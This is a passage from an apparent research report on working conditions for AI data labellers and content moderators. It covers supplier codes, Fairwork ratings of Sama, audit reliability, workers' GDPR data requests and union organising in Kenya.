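Anthropic does not appear to publish a supplier code. In the system card for its Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 models, a document mainly about safety tests, Anthropic says it works only with data platforms that share its belief in fair pay and safe workplaces. Its procurement contracts require these platforms to follow its "crowd worker wellness standards". The other five companies publish more, though not always about data work.

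| Company | Pay | Mental health | Subcontractors | Complaints | Audit rights | Lists data work suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Legal minimum; no compulsory unpaid data work | Specific rules for data work | Must adopt the code or an equivalent | Anonymous line to OpenAI | Yes | No |
| Google | Legal minimum | No specific rule | Must comply | Anonymous channel run by the supplier | Yes | No |
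| Microsoft | Legal minimum | General safety rules | Yearly training | Line to Microsoft | Yes | No |
| Amazon | Legal minimum | General safety rules | Must comply | Through Amazon, the supplier or a third party | Yes | No |
| Meta | Legal minimum, for priority hardware suppliers | No specific rule | Same rules as the hardware supplier | Line to Meta | For hardware suppliers | No |
| Anthropic | "Fair and ethical", with no figure | Unpublished standards | Unpublished | Unpublished | Unpublished | No |

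None of the five public codes requires a living wage. Ethical Consumer, a British organisation that rates companies, marked Amazon down for this and for its rules on hours and regular employment. It gave Amazon credit for publishing a list of its direct suppliers, but the list covers the makers of Amazon's own-brand products, not the firms that label its data.

OpenAI's code has the most detailed public rules on data work. Contractors must warn applicants about psychologically unsafe tasks, provide regular breaks, and either rotate tasks or limit exposure. Workers can pause or refuse an unsafe task without retaliation, and contractors may not demand unpaid work or an excessive pace to meet targets. If OpenAI and Sama had followed these rules in 2021, the Kenyan labellers could have refused to label the worst passages.

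The code is weaker on how much protection workers must get. It normally caps the working week at 60 hours, but it sets no numerical limit on how much disturbing material a worker may see. It requires only "appropriate" measures, and support "where needed". A worker who refuses a task keeps her "legally owed pay", which may be nothing if a platform pays her per task. The contractor must limit exposure even when OpenAI decides which tasks to send, but a contractor that receives only descriptions of child abuse has no milder work to rotate its workers onto.

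OpenAI's complaint rules could help workers bound by secrecy agreements. Contractors may not discourage anyone from reporting concerns to OpenAI or a government authority, and they must open their own complaint channels to platform and remote workers. The rule does not mention doctors or co-workers, so it would not clearly free a moderator to talk to them.

Google's code covers services as well as goods, and it also applies to suppliers of Google's parent, Alphabet, and of Alphabet's other businesses. Its health and safety section lists chemical, physical and ergonomic hazards but not disturbing content. The code also has a rule on pay, but Silva cites a 2025 investigation by the magazine *Equal Times* in which Filipino workers who labelled data for Alphabet's self-driving cars through Scale AI reported earning less than the legal minimum.

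Scale replied to Silva that people on its Remotasks platform were independent contractors and that it had safeguards to keep their earnings at or above the local minimum wage. If the workers were self-employed and not covered by minimum-wage law, Google's rule that suppliers pay "legally mandated wages" would have given them no additional pay protection.

Under its public programme, Meta assesses every supplier before hiring it, including on human rights and safety, but its continuing audits, worker surveys and correction plans concentrate on "priority manufacturing suppliers". Meta rates the risk of forced labour in its own operations as fairly low, partly because they involve little manual labour, though it accepts that contract workers in some countries face a higher risk.

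After the Ghanaian allegations, Meta said its moderation contracts required counselling and above-average pay. A worker who makes parts for Meta's camera glasses may have a published code and regular audits, while a worker who labels the glasses' recordings has to rely on contract terms she cannot read.

### An electronics code for people who work at home

Much of the wording in these codes comes from the Responsible Business Alliance (RBA), an industry body that electronics companies founded in 2004. Meta applies the RBA's code to its priority hardware suppliers, and Google and OpenAI have aligned their own codes with it. The code covers labour, health and safety, the environment, ethics and management. It requires legal wages but not a living wage, and normally limits the working week to 60 hours, with one day off in seven.

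The RBA wrote these rules for factories whose workers may also live in company dormitories. Some of them would still help a self-employed person who labels images at home:

| Rule | How it fits a labeller at home |
|---|---|
| No recruitment fees | Well: a platform could not charge her to join or train |
| Clear pay statements | Well: a statement could list each rejected task |
| Legal minimum wage | Poorly: the minimum often does not cover self-employed people |
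| 60-hour week | Poorly: she may use three platforms, each counting only its own paid time |
| Records of work-related illness | Partly: a platform would have to ask her about symptoms |
| Machine guards, clean canteens, safe dormitories | Not at all |

The RBA code leaves out the rules that a labeller working at home needs most, which cover unpaid tests, disturbing images, rejected work and sudden account closure. OpenAI's section on data work covers some of these issues, but it does not include rules on when a client may reject a finished task or whether the client must still pay for it.

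### Partnership on AI's guidance

Partnership on AI, a non-profit organisation that brings together AI companies, academics and campaign groups, has written guidance specifically for data work, which it calls "data enrichment". Its guidelines from 2022 ask clients to do five things:

- pay workers more than the local living wage;
- run a pilot before starting a project;
- choose workers who suit the task;
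- test the instructions;
- give workers a regular way to communicate with the client.

The pilot matters for pay because it tells the client how long a task really takes:

minimum pay per task = hourly living wage × minutes per task ÷ 60

GLWC's estimate for Lake Naivasha, $315 a month, is about $1.62 an hour over a 45-hour week. If workers in a pilot needed three minutes per image, the client would have to pay at least eight cents per image. The rate would have to be higher for self-employed workers, in line with the living tariff. A client that guessed one minute per image would set the rate at less than three cents.

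Partnership on AI's *Responsible AI Starts with the Data Supply Chain* (2026) announced final versions of two further tools. One helps clients question contractors about how they treat workers, and the other sets out what clients should monitor and publish. Both are voluntary. Partnership on AI is also supporting Business for Social Responsibility, a corporate sustainability group, which is forming an industry working group on labour rights in data work.

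Google DeepMind is the clearest example of a company that reports using the guidance. It worked with Partnership on AI on a case study in 2022. In the 2023 technical report on its first Gemini models, DeepMind says that it based its rules for data work on the guidance and that its vendor contracts require at least a local living wage. That is a higher standard than the one in Google's public supplier code. But DeepMind did not publish the contracts or the wage figures, so labellers cannot check whether their pay meets the standard.

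There is little evidence that the guidelines are used more widely. Partnership on AI's *AI and Human Rights* describes a webinar on the subject with speakers from Cisco, Intel and Google DeepMind, but sending a speaker does not mean that a company has changed its contracts. The same article reports that the OECD included the guidelines in its due diligence guidance on AI. This may matter more in the long run, because they could serve as a benchmark in a complaint under the OECD Guidelines.

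### Whether workers can enforce a code

The best-known test of a code's legal force is *Doe v. Wal-Mart*, which the US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit decided in 2009. Workers at factories in China, Bangladesh, Indonesia, Swaziland and Nicaragua sued the retailer, which had put its code into its contracts with their employers. Under the code, suppliers had to obey local labour law, and Wal-Mart said it would inspect factories and could cancel orders if suppliers broke the rules. The workers alleged that Wal-Mart inspected too little, and that the low prices it paid and its short deadlines forced suppliers to break the code.

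The court rejected all the workers' claims without a trial. The workers argued that Wal-Mart had promised to monitor the factories for their benefit, but the judges held that it had kept a right to inspect without taking on a duty to do so. Suppliers had made their promise of decent conditions to Wal-Mart, so it gave the workers no claim against the company.

The court also rejected the workers' other arguments. Prices, deadlines and quality standards were ordinary terms of a supply contract, and they did not give Wal-Mart the day-to-day control that would have made it a joint employer. Wal-Mart also had no duty under negligence law to prevent the workers' employers from abusing them. The workers claimed that Wal-Mart had profited unjustly from their mistreatment, but the court found the connection between Wal-Mart and the workers too remote.

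AI companies' current codes use similar wording. Google refers to audits that it "may initiate", and OpenAI "may take appropriate action" over serious or persistent breaches. Under the reasoning in *Doe*, a labeller could not sue either company for failing to act. Meta's moderators have a stronger case for joint employment than the factory workers in *Doe* had, but that case depends on how Meta controlled their work, not on whether it had a code.

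*Doe* did not rule out a claim against the contractor, which had made the promise. In *Goonewardene v. ADP* (2019), the Supreme Court of California held that an outsider can enforce a contract if she would benefit from it, benefiting her was a motivating purpose of the parties, and letting her sue fits their aims and reasonable expectations. The court then rejected an employee's claim against her employer's payroll company.

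Many commercial contracts allow only the companies that signed them to enforce their terms, so a labeller cannot sue under the contract when a contractor breaks a client's pay rule. Without such a term, the labeller could argue that the rule was there to protect workers. The contractor would reply that the client wanted to protect its reputation and that neither company expected workers to sue.

Later cases over garment factories have mostly gone against workers too. After the Rana Plaza building in Bangladesh collapsed in 2013, killing more than 1,100 people, victims sued retailers in Delaware and Ontario. Courts in both places dismissed the claims. The Ontario courts, applying Bangladeshi law, held that the retailer Loblaw did not owe the workers a duty of care merely because it had adopted standards for its suppliers.

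English courts have been more open to such claims. In *Vedanta*, the UK Supreme Court said that a parent company may owe a duty if it publicly claims to supervise its subsidiaries, even if it does not. The workers suing Dyson relied partly on the company's standards for its suppliers. Neither case established that a client's code creates a duty to an independent contractor's staff, but both make that argument easier to bring in England than in California.

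### The argument over price and deadlines

Many critics think codes fail because the client that writes them also sets the price and the deadline. Breaks, milder tasks and independent clinicians cost money, so if the client picks the cheapest bid, a contractor that provides them will lose to one that only promises them. Partnership on AI found that clients spread decisions affecting data workers across several teams, so the people who negotiate the price may have no responsibility for the code.

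Contractors' statements support part of this argument. Silva reports that Telus told investors that losing major contracts was a serious risk and that clients might push for lower prices. Nobody has published a broad survey of prices in data work, but there is one for other industries. In 2017 the ILO's *Purchasing practices and working conditions in global supply chains* reported that 39 per cent of suppliers had accepted orders priced below their production costs. The share was higher in clothing and textiles.

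OpenAI paid Sama enough that Sama could have paid its workers more, so low prices cannot explain every breach. Still, the AI companies' codes put nearly all the duties on the contractor. In its 2022 supplier manual, Amazon advises suppliers that orders, payment terms and timelines should not conflict with legally required wages, but suppliers have little control over what Amazon itself pays. In their public codes, OpenAI and Google do not promise to pay suppliers enough to cover the cost of compliance.

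Defenders reply that a code lets clients use their buying power to raise standards. Google showed that power when it quickly moved to cut ties with Scale AI after Meta announced its stake in the company, reportedly to keep Google's plans from Meta. Google was said to account for about a fifth of Scale's income. A client that can leave so quickly to protect its business secrets could make an equally serious threat over unpaid wages, and a code would give it contractual grounds.

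A published code is also a promise that others can use against the company. The activist Marc Kasky sued Nike over its public claims about conditions in its suppliers' factories. In *Kasky v. Nike* (2002), the Supreme Court of California held that such statements could fall under the state's false advertising laws. Nike settled the following year for $1.5 million, which went to a labour monitoring group, not to factory workers.

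Such a claim works best against a specific statement of fact. A court could test DeepMind's statement that its contracts require a living wage. A code that sets out what suppliers "shall" do is much harder to prove false, because a supplier's breach does not mean that the client lied about its rules.

Clients could enforce their codes, but there is little sign that they do for data workers. No AI company has publicly documented using its code to secure back pay or medical treatment for a contractor's data workers abroad. Meta did say that Sama fell short of its standards, but it said so when ending the contract, and the workers lost their jobs. Companies may have settled other cases privately, but they would have good reason to publicise a success, so the lack of public examples is some evidence that such cases are rare.

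In 2019 Google announced that its US contractors would have to pay workers at least $15 an hour and provide health insurance. The Appen workers who rated Google's search results and chatbot answers earned less, and they campaigned for Google to apply the standard to them. Pressure from the workers and their union, rather than an audit, won them a raise to $14.50, still below the $15 minimum.

In April 2024 Reuters reported that Google was dropping the $15 requirement. Google wanted to make clear that it did not employ its contractors' staff, while US regulators were considering broader rules on joint employment. A specific wage standard can look like an employer's control over pay, so the law may discourage clients from setting the kind of rule that would help workers most.

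Contracts can also place duties on the client. A working group of the American Bar Association published model clauses in 2021 under which buyer and supplier share responsibility for human rights. The buyer agrees to purchase responsibly, including by considering the cost of compliance when it negotiates a price, and to help repair harm it contributed to. If OpenAI or Meta adopted such clauses, a contractor could cite the client's promise when refusing a deadline that required unpaid overtime. Workers would still depend on the contractor to object, because the model clauses do not let them sue.

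## Audits, ratings and workers' own records

Clients that write supplier codes usually check whether contractors follow them through social audits, in which private auditors inspect working conditions. Researchers and certifiers also publish assessments of contractors, and a few moderators have used European privacy law to obtain the records their employers hold about them.

### Who pays and who sees the result

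Audits, ratings and certificates can all rest on the same evidence, such as payslips and interviews. They differ in other ways:

| | Social audit | Public rating | Certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who usually pays | The client or the contractor | The rater or its funders | The company that wants the certificate |
| Who sees the result | Whoever paid, and anyone they choose to show | Anyone | The public sees a pass, though not always the reasons |
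| What follows failure | A correction plan, or in the end a lost contract | Bad publicity | No certificate, or its withdrawal |

Audits, ratings and workers' own records do not give workers a right to back pay or treatment. A failed audit can hurt a contractor more than a bad rating or workers' records can, because the client may take its business elsewhere, but the workers may never learn what the auditor wrote. They can read a public rating, but the client is free to ignore it.

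### An audit of a data-work office, step by step

In June 2024 Sama (2024) announced that it had scored 98.6 per cent in an audit for a large supplier to the car industry. The auditors reviewed documents, listened to presentations, walked the office floors and interviewed randomly chosen employees. Sama did not name the auditor, which it described in one place as the client itself and in another as an "auditing company".

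Auditors usually start by comparing contracts, payslips and timesheets with the code, which is a good way to find wages below the legal minimum. But a timesheet shows only the hours that the contractor counts. For example, a labeller who earns KSh 30,805 a month, Sama's 2025 salary floor, appears to earn KSh 158 an hour if her timesheet shows 45 hours a week. If she also spends seven unpaid hours a week correcting tasks, she earns KSh 137. Auditors could find the unpaid hours by comparing the timesheet with log-in times in the labelling software, if the contractor or client let them see those.

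Managers can describe the company's policies in presentations, but auditors need other evidence to know whether supervisors follow them. On the production floor, auditors can check the exits, lighting and first-aid boxes. Like labour inspectors, they can't tell how much violent material a moderator has watched without the task records, which the client may hold. Sama restricted each production floor to the staff of one project, so an auditor working for one client might never see the work done for another.

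Audit visits to a workplace miss people who work at home. GIZ points out that companies have no duty to disclose the digital evidence that could replace a visit, such as task logs, pay rates and rejected work.

Interviews can fill some of these gaps if workers feel safe enough to talk. A labeller on a short contract has good reason to be careful when the contractor knows whom the auditors have met. To address this in *Fairwork AI Ratings 2023*, Cant, Ustek Spilda and colleagues (2023) interviewed employees whom the contractor, Sama, had invited, as well as current and former employees whom the researchers found through other workers without Sama's knowledge.

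One of their interviewees, whom they call Abbo, had been labelling for the same project in Uganda since 2019. Her daily target had risen from 500 tasks to 800, and she said client demand had kept her working seven days a week for over a year. An auditor could record the long hours as Sama's violation, but would also have to examine the client's deadlines and volumes to find out whether the client had caused them. Few clients would pay an auditor to do that.

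The only faults Sama mentions in its *98.6% CSR audit score* are that it needed more and newer first-aid kits and better placed and signposted fire extinguishers. It says the auditors rated its living wage standard and overtime limits highly. Fairwork later found fault with Sama's living wage calculation and its unpaid compulsory work. The two scores are not comparable, because the assessments had different dates and scopes, and the client's audit also covered the environment and business ethics. But a client that saw only the 98.6 per cent score would have had little reason to ask about either problem.

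### How Fairwork awards its points

Fairwork rates companies in the AI supply chain on five principles, each worth two points. A company can earn the second point only if it has earned the first. A company would therefore get neither point for pay if it paid a living wage for contracted hours but demanded so much unpaid overtime that hourly pay fell below the legal minimum.

| Principle | First point | Second point | Sama, 2023 | Sama, 2025 | Humans in the Loop, 2025 |
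|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | Minimum wage for all hours worked | Living wage for all hours worked | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Conditions | Protection from the risks of the task | Paid leave and help with health costs | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Contracts | Clear terms under local law | Secure employment | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Management | No bullying or retaliation, and a right of appeal | Limits on surveillance, and explanations of automated decisions | 0 | 0 | 2 |
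| Representation | Freedom to organise, and a written offer to bargain | A recognised union, or a real say in running the company | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | | | **5** | **3** | **6** |

Fairwork researchers read the company's documents, question its managers and interview workers. External reviewers then score the evidence independently, everyone meets to agree a provisional score, and the company can send more evidence before the score becomes final. A missing point means Fairwork could not confirm that the company met the standard, but does not prove that the company broke it. A company may therefore score badly only because it refused access.

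### Sama's two scores

Sama invited the first assessment in 2023. The Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental initiative, supported the research, and Sama did not pay for it and could not veto the findings. The researchers visited three of Sama's offices and conducted 46 interviews. At first Sama appeared to meet none of the principles, although it had a reputation as an ethical employer. Some people had worked for years on contracts of one or three months, and a worker who was behind on her targets knew that Sama might not renew her contract. Sama's senior managers said they hadn't known how common the one-month contracts were.

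Fairwork presented these findings in August 2023. By December, Sama had made or promised 24 changes, and its score had risen from zero to five. The company limited the working week to 45 hours, or 58 with overtime, and began to phase out software that monitored workers' screens. About 4,000 workers were due pay rises of up to 15 per cent. Cant and colleagues called Sama's response commendable.

Two years later Fairwork could not confirm that Sama had carried out seven of the 24 changes. For instance, Sama had not made one-year contracts the default, and it still offered no permanent contracts. Workers continued to report bullying, favouritism and pressure to work unpaid overtime under threat of dismissal. Sama lost its points for a living wage and for paid leave and health costs, the latter because those benefits did not cover casual workers.

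Sama's score probably fell from five to three because the first score was too generous, rather than because conditions got worse. In 2023 Fairwork gave points for some policies that Sama had only just adopted, and four months was too short to find out whether supervisors followed them. In 2025 it gave points only for changes already in practice. It also found some improvements, such as contracts that now lasted as long as the project.

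During the second assessment, Sama made or promised another 22 changes. It extended its policy on workplace illness and injury to cover mental health conditions caused by work, and stopped giving new mothers night shifts for at least five months after they returned. It also began setting daily targets automatically from the team's average output. Fairwork accepted this as a way to fit targets to normal hours, but if some workers stay late without pay to meet their targets, their extra output raises everyone's target unless the system counts those hours.

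### Humans in the Loop

Humans in the Loop is a Bulgarian social enterprise that gives labelling work to people affected by conflict. It contracts some of them directly and reaches the rest through charities and small firms, mostly in the Middle East and Africa. It had about 125 active workers per quarter, most of them in Syria. For *Fairwork AI Ratings 2024/5*, Alyanak, Brittain and colleagues (2025) received 19 survey replies and conducted six interviews between June 2024 and May 2025.

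Humans in the Loop's documents showed a minimum rate of €4 an hour, but some workers received much less after intermediaries deducted bank charges, currency conversion fees and tax. In late 2024 the company began asking at least a tenth of its workers each quarter how much they had received. The first round showed that workers in some places could be losing up to 40 per cent, which would leave €2.40 an hour. An auditor who checked only what the company paid its partners would have missed these losses. The company then raised the minimum to €5 and capped deductions for bank and conversion fees at 10 per cent, so a worker should now receive at least €4.50 an hour before tax.

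The company made 14 changes in all. It gave subcontracted workers a way to contact its managers directly, which some had lacked. It also changed a rule under which workers who withdrew from tasks three times received no work for six months. Withdrawals for a documented reason, such as illness or caring for a relative, no longer count towards the three.

Humans in the Loop scored twice as many points as Sama in 2025, but its jobs are not necessarily twice as good. Its workers are freelancers with no paid leave and no guarantee of another project, while most of Sama's were employees. The evidence on Humans in the Loop is also weaker, because the company and its partners circulated the invitation to take part, and Alyanak and colleagues could not recruit workers from every partner.

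### Fairwork's certificate

Fairwork also offers a certificate, mainly for clients. *Building Fair AI Supply Chains*, published by Fairwork, describes two versions. For the shorter one, "Fairwork Onboard", Fairwork maps the client's suppliers, looks for risks and draws up an improvement plan. For the longer one, "Fairwork Endorsed", the client also carries out the plan and passes a follow-up evaluation, usually one or two years later.

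The first label is easy to misread because a client can earn it by finding out that its data labellers work unpaid overtime and planning to address it. Only the second label requires evidence of improvement. Fairwork names no certified company and gives no price in its description of the scheme. If the clients pay, Fairwork will have to judge its own customers, which it did not have to do when it rated Sama in 2023.

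### How a total can hide a failure

B Corp is a better-known certificate for companies that claim to benefit society as well as their owners. According to the law firm Linklaters, its old rules required a company to score 80 out of 200 points across five areas (governance, workers, community, environment and customers), with no minimum in any of them.

A labelling company would pass with 82 points if it earned 30 for its community work, 22 for the environment, 15 for governance, 10 for customers and 5 for its treatment of workers. A company with 15 points in each area would fail with 75, although it treats its workers better.

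Sama held B Corp certification while Fairwork was assessing it. In June 2025 Sama announced that it had qualified again with 118.4 points, up from 98.5 in 2020 (Sama, 2025). Four months later Fairwork gave it a final score of three out of ten. The B Corp total does not show how Sama scored on workers, but Sama could have scored 38 points lower there and still passed. Fairwork's total has a milder form of the same weakness, since Humans in the Loop scored six without a point for representation. But Fairwork sets no pass mark and prints the score for each principle beside the total.

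B Lab, the non-profit organisation that runs B Corp, has since abandoned its points system. Pioneers Post's *B Corp launches new standards as ‘complete reimagining’ of certification* (2025) reports that companies must now meet standards in each of seven topics, so strong results in one can no longer offset weak results in another. The trade publication Just Food lists fair work and human rights among the seven. B Lab also promised third-party checks from 2026, according to GIZ. A company could still pass wrongly if those checks rely on the same timesheets and office visits as an ordinary social audit.

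### What other industries show about auditors

No large study has examined how accurately auditors report on data work. The best evidence comes from factories, where clients have used social audits for decades.

Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016), in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, analysed nearly 17,000 audits of almost 6,000 suppliers by one large auditing firm. The audits took place in 66 countries between 2004 and 2006, according to Human Rights Watch. Auditors recorded fewer violations when:

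- the supplier paid for the audit instead of the buyer;
- someone on the team had audited the same supplier before;
- the team had less experience or training;
- everyone on the team was a man.

These figures count the violations auditors recorded, which may differ from conditions in the factory. A returning auditor might record fewer violations because the supplier had corrected the earlier ones, and suppliers that pay for their own audits may differ from other suppliers. Leniency is also a plausible part of the explanation, because auditors told Human Rights Watch that people had asked them to delete findings, or to pass on serious ones by phone or email and leave them out of the report.

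The finding about payment probably applies to data work, because a labelling contractor has the same interest in a clean report as a shirt factory. Training may matter even more, because an auditor trained to spot hidden child workers in a factory may not know how to find unpaid hours in a software log. The result for all-male teams is also relevant, since women at Sama reported sexual harassment. However, the study does not establish why mixed teams recorded more violations.

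In the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution, a trial tested the effect of changing the auditors' incentives. According to 3ie, which funds evaluations of development programmes, the trial covered 473 plants. About half continued to choose and pay their own auditors. For the other 233, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent teams repeated some of the measurements, and in the second year the auditors earned a bonus for accuracy.

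Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues found in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that auditors under the old system routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true level was higher. The auditors reported that about 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for particles in smoke, but the real share was 59 per cent. The new system reduced false reports of compliance by about 80 per cent, and the plants then cut their pollution.

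The plants that got the new system were picked by chance, so differences between the plants cannot explain this result. But the researchers introduced random assignment, the central fee and the repeat checks together, so nobody can tell how much each contributed to the improvement.

An industry fund could assign auditors to labelling firms in the same way, and the auditors should then report more honestly on anything a second team can check. That team could check pay and hours by comparing software logs with bank transfers, but it would find workers' fear of a supervisor much harder to verify. Working conditions also may not improve as pollution did in Gujarat, where a state regulator received the reports and could punish the plants. A client that learns the truth about its contractor may decide to do nothing.

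In August 2012, the Ali Enterprises clothing factory in Karachi obtained SA8000, a respected certificate for working conditions. Weeks later, a fire there killed more than 250 people. Short and colleagues note that some could not get out because of locked emergency exits and barred windows, which the standard forbids. A Pakistani court later found that arsonists had started the fire, but that does not explain how the factory passed. The case shows that auditors can miss or ignore a deadly hazard that anyone walking through the building could have seen, although one disaster cannot show how often certificates are wrong. Content moderators' exposure to violent videos is much less visible than hazards such as barred windows.

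### Moderators ask for their own files

Workers can sometimes obtain evidence without an auditor. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right to a copy of the personal data an organisation holds about them. The organisation must normally reply within a month, or within three if the request is complicated.

For *Auditing African Content Moderators' Working Conditions* (2026), Tighanimine, Pidoux and colleagues helped five former workers in Kenya and Nigeria use this right. Three wrote to Teleperformance, which owns Majorel, and two to Sama, which had an office in the Netherlands. The workers listed the data they knew the companies had collected, asked each company to confirm that it held data about them, and then requested the data by category. They sent up to three reminders when the replies were incomplete. The exchange lasted from November 2024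 to March 2025.

Both companies first answered that Kenyan law applied and not the GDPR. After the workers pointed to the companies' European operations, both sent something:

| Worker | Received | Missing |
|---|---|---|
| Teleperformance, first | Appointment letter, data form, policy on keeping records | Job description |
| Teleperformance, second | Data form, policy on keeping records | Contract |
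| Teleperformance, third | Contract, job offer, data form | Job description |
| Sama, first | Contract, secrecy agreement, background checks | Payslips, a performance rating |
| Sama, second | Contract, secrecy agreement, training and employment records | Some personal records that Sama sent the first worker |

Teleperformance also sent its three former workers a link to their payslips. Two could no longer log in, and the third could not download the files. One of the company's replies linked to a broken web page. The first copy of one secrecy agreement that Sama provided was missing a page containing eight of the 17 clauses, and the worker had to ask again for the rest.

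### What the files contained

One Teleperformance worker's letter gave his job title as "Swahili customer representative". He had moderated content, although he said the company told him at hiring that he would only translate. A Sama document described the job as helping "our community" and resolving inquiries with empathy. It mentioned reports of abusive content but did not include the words "content moderation" or a warning that the material could be traumatic. A moderator whose only written job description is of customer service may have trouble proving what the job involved when claiming compensation for a mental illness.

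The Teleperformance contracts set a working week of 45 to 48 hours and let managers require more. Sama's contracts required employees to work outside business hours when necessary, without extra pay. Fairwork's findings support this account of Sama's contracts, because Sama agreed in 2025 to remove similar wording from its templates. One Sama worker had two one-year renewals, followed by one for a week and one for three months.

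Teleperformance paid one worker KSh 30,000 a month and another KSh 36,000, both including the housing allowance. The two Sama moderators received KSh 40,000 a month plus an allowance of KSh 20,000. Both companies offered bonuses of up to 20 per cent of monthly pay for meeting targets, but did not specify the targets in the contracts.

Sama's two secrecy agreements treated information about employees and the company's operations as confidential for five years after the job ended, and allowed Sama to seek a court order against anyone who broke them. Tighanimine and colleagues argue that this could stop workers from discussing even their own hours. The agreements also named slightly different Sama companies, which could matter to a worker deciding whom to sue.

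Five workers cannot represent the industry, and these five had already spoken publicly against it. That matters less than it would in a survey, because the companies wrote the documents. But a contract records what the parties agreed, not what happened. Some of the workers said they had met their targets and received no bonus, and only payslips and performance records could confirm that.

### Legal limits of a data request

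It is uncertain whether the GDPR gave these workers a right to their files. Tighanimine and colleagues say it applies to any organisation that moves personal data into or out of the EU, wherever the people concerned live. The text of the law is narrower, and whether it covers someone outside the EU generally depends on whether a company handled their data "in the context of the activities" of an office inside the EU. The workers could argue that they are covered because Teleperformance has its headquarters in Paris and Sama has a Dutch office, but no court or regulator ruled on these requests. The companies may have answered only to avoid a dispute.

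The workers may not have needed European law. Kenya's Data Protection Act of 2019 also gives people access to data that companies hold about them, although GIZ writes that only the GDPR provides for such requests. Sama and Teleperformance insisted that Kenyan law applied, but it imposes a similar duty. The GDPR's main advantage is that a European regulator can impose much larger fines.

Under either law, workers who ask too late may find that their records are gone. Teleperformance told one worker that it deleted attendance records, performance reviews and system logs 12 or 20 months after an employee left. A worker would need those records to prove unpaid overtime. Current employees could ask before the company deletes anything, but they risk reprisals. Anyone who uses the files in public may also face a claim under the secrecy agreement, so they need a lawyer first.

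A data access request covers only data about the person who makes it. It would not produce the outsourcing contract between Meta and Sama, which the companies also kept from the Kenyan court, or the price that Meta paid. It could produce a moderator's task history, but that may be in the client's system, and the five workers wrote only to their former employers. A Facebook moderator could send the same request to Meta's Irish company, which has a much weaker argument that the GDPR does not apply to it, and ask for every task, time and target that the moderation software recorded about her.

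## Unions and binding agreements

A moderator who obtains her own task records still has to use them against an employer that can decline to renew her contract. Grace, the night-shift worker at Sama, told Arends that after a Swedish newspaper revealed what Meta's camera glasses recorded, managers looked for the leaker and threatened to "deal with" them. A supplier code may forbid such threats, but the worker has to rely on the client to enforce it, and the auditor may not return for a year.

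Collective bargaining, in which a union negotiates pay and conditions with an employer, can help with both problems. A union representative can report a breach without saying who noticed it. A successful negotiation produces a collective agreement, a contract that the workers' side can enforce. Once Kenya's Employment and Labour Relations Court registers the agreement, its terms become part of each covered employee's own contract. If the agreement promised pay for time spent correcting tasks, a labeller could sue for the missing wages. The factory workers in *Doe v. Wal-Mart* could not sue for missing wages under the retailer's code.

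### Winning recognition

A Kenyan employer must recognise a union that represents a simple majority of its eligible employees, as Oraro's *Legal Analysis of Trade Union Recognition and Collective Bargaining* explains. Short contracts make a majority hard to keep. Suppose 160 of the 300 moderators in an office join a union. If the contractor lets 20 members' contracts lapse and replaces them with people who have not joined, the union has 140 members and needs 151.

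A dispute over recognition can also outlast the contracts. The Communication Workers Union of Kenya (COWU), which also organises moderators, says it had recruited 174 employees of a delivery company by February 2025. The company refused to sign a recognition agreement, and the court did not rule until January 2026, in *Communication Workers Union of Kenya v Speedaf Logistics Kenya* (2026).

Kenyan courts can protect union members from reprisals. IndustriALL's *Kenyan court upholds trade union rights* (2025) describes how a manufacturing firm suspended 11 workers without pay for refusing to leave a metalworkers' union. About five months after the dispute began, the court ordered the firm to reinstate them.

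### Organisations of data workers

In May 2023, more than 150 moderators of Facebook, TikTok and ChatGPT announced in Nairobi that they would form the African Content Moderators Union, according to Hellerstein (2023), in *In Nairobi's Silicon Savanna, African workers are taking on Big Tech*. That figure counts supporters of the plan rather than dues-paying members, and Kenyan law requires a union to register before it can act as one. The group is better known for lawsuits, research and campaigns over pay and mental health care than for bargaining with an employer.

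Kenya's Data Labelers Association also admits platform workers. More than 300 people joined within about a week of its launch in early 2025, Computer Weekly reported. As an association, it cannot demand recognition from an employer, though freelancers who work on several platforms have no single employer to bargain with anyway. Its president, Joan Kinyua, told Arends that if she worked directly for Meta, the company would pay her well and protect her from harm.

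The Global Trade Union Alliance of Content Moderators links national unions. It began in Nairobi on 30 April 2025 with support from UNI Global Union, the international federation that had complained about Teleperformance under the OECD Guidelines. Civic Tech Guide's *Global Trade Union Alliance of Content Moderators* lists founding unions in Colombia, Ghana, Kenya, Morocco, the Philippines, Poland, Portugal, Tunisia and Turkey. The alliance wants to bargain with technology companies as well as their contractors. In June 2025 it called on TikTok, Meta, Alphabet and OpenAI to adopt eight safety protocols throughout their supply chains, according to UNI Global Union's *Global content moderators alliance demands Mental Health Protocols in Tech supply chain* (2025).

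| Subject | What the alliance demands |
|---|---|
| Exposure | At most one hour a day and five a week of the worst material, with rotation to milder work |
| Targets | No quotas for the worst material, and a right to challenge automated decisions on pay or dismissal |
| Training | Paid training before any exposure and every year after; secrecy agreements must not cover health or working conditions |
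| Care | Independent therapists, at least one 45-minute individual session a month, and support for 24 months after the contract |
| Jobs | Permanent contracts and a living wage |
| Safety committees | Worker representatives chosen by election, and regular audits |
| Migrants | Contracts in their own language, housing they choose, and permits not tied to one employer where possible |
| Unions | Recognition, access to the workplace and no interference |

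UNI Global Union's *The People Behind the Screens* bases the protocols on a survey of 206 moderators, interviews with more than 40 in six countries, and practice in jobs such as policing and emergency dispatch. In the survey, 81 per cent wanted employers to do more for mental health, but this share may not be typical because a union that campaigns on the subject ran the survey.

The interviews are more useful because they show how protections fail. Moderators could blur images, but they had to remove the blur to label precisely, and using the blur hurt their performance scores. Two said they could switch off the worst material, but then received few or no tasks and no pay for the time. An auditor who checked only whether the switch existed would record compliance, while a safety committee of people who used the software would know that using the switch left them with little or no work.

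The exposure limit is much more specific than anything in the clients' published codes. It would also be expensive. If a client sent an office 1,000 hours of violent material a week, the contractor would need at least 200 moderators to keep each one within five hours a week. To give them all a 40-hour week, the client would have to supply another 7,000 hours of milder work.

Spence and DeMarco's survey linked daily exposure to the most distress. This supports a limit, but not the alliance's exact one, which would still allow an hour of exposure every working day. The protocols also recommend blurring and greyscale, despite their poor results in Lewitzka and colleagues' experiments.

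### Dismissals after organising

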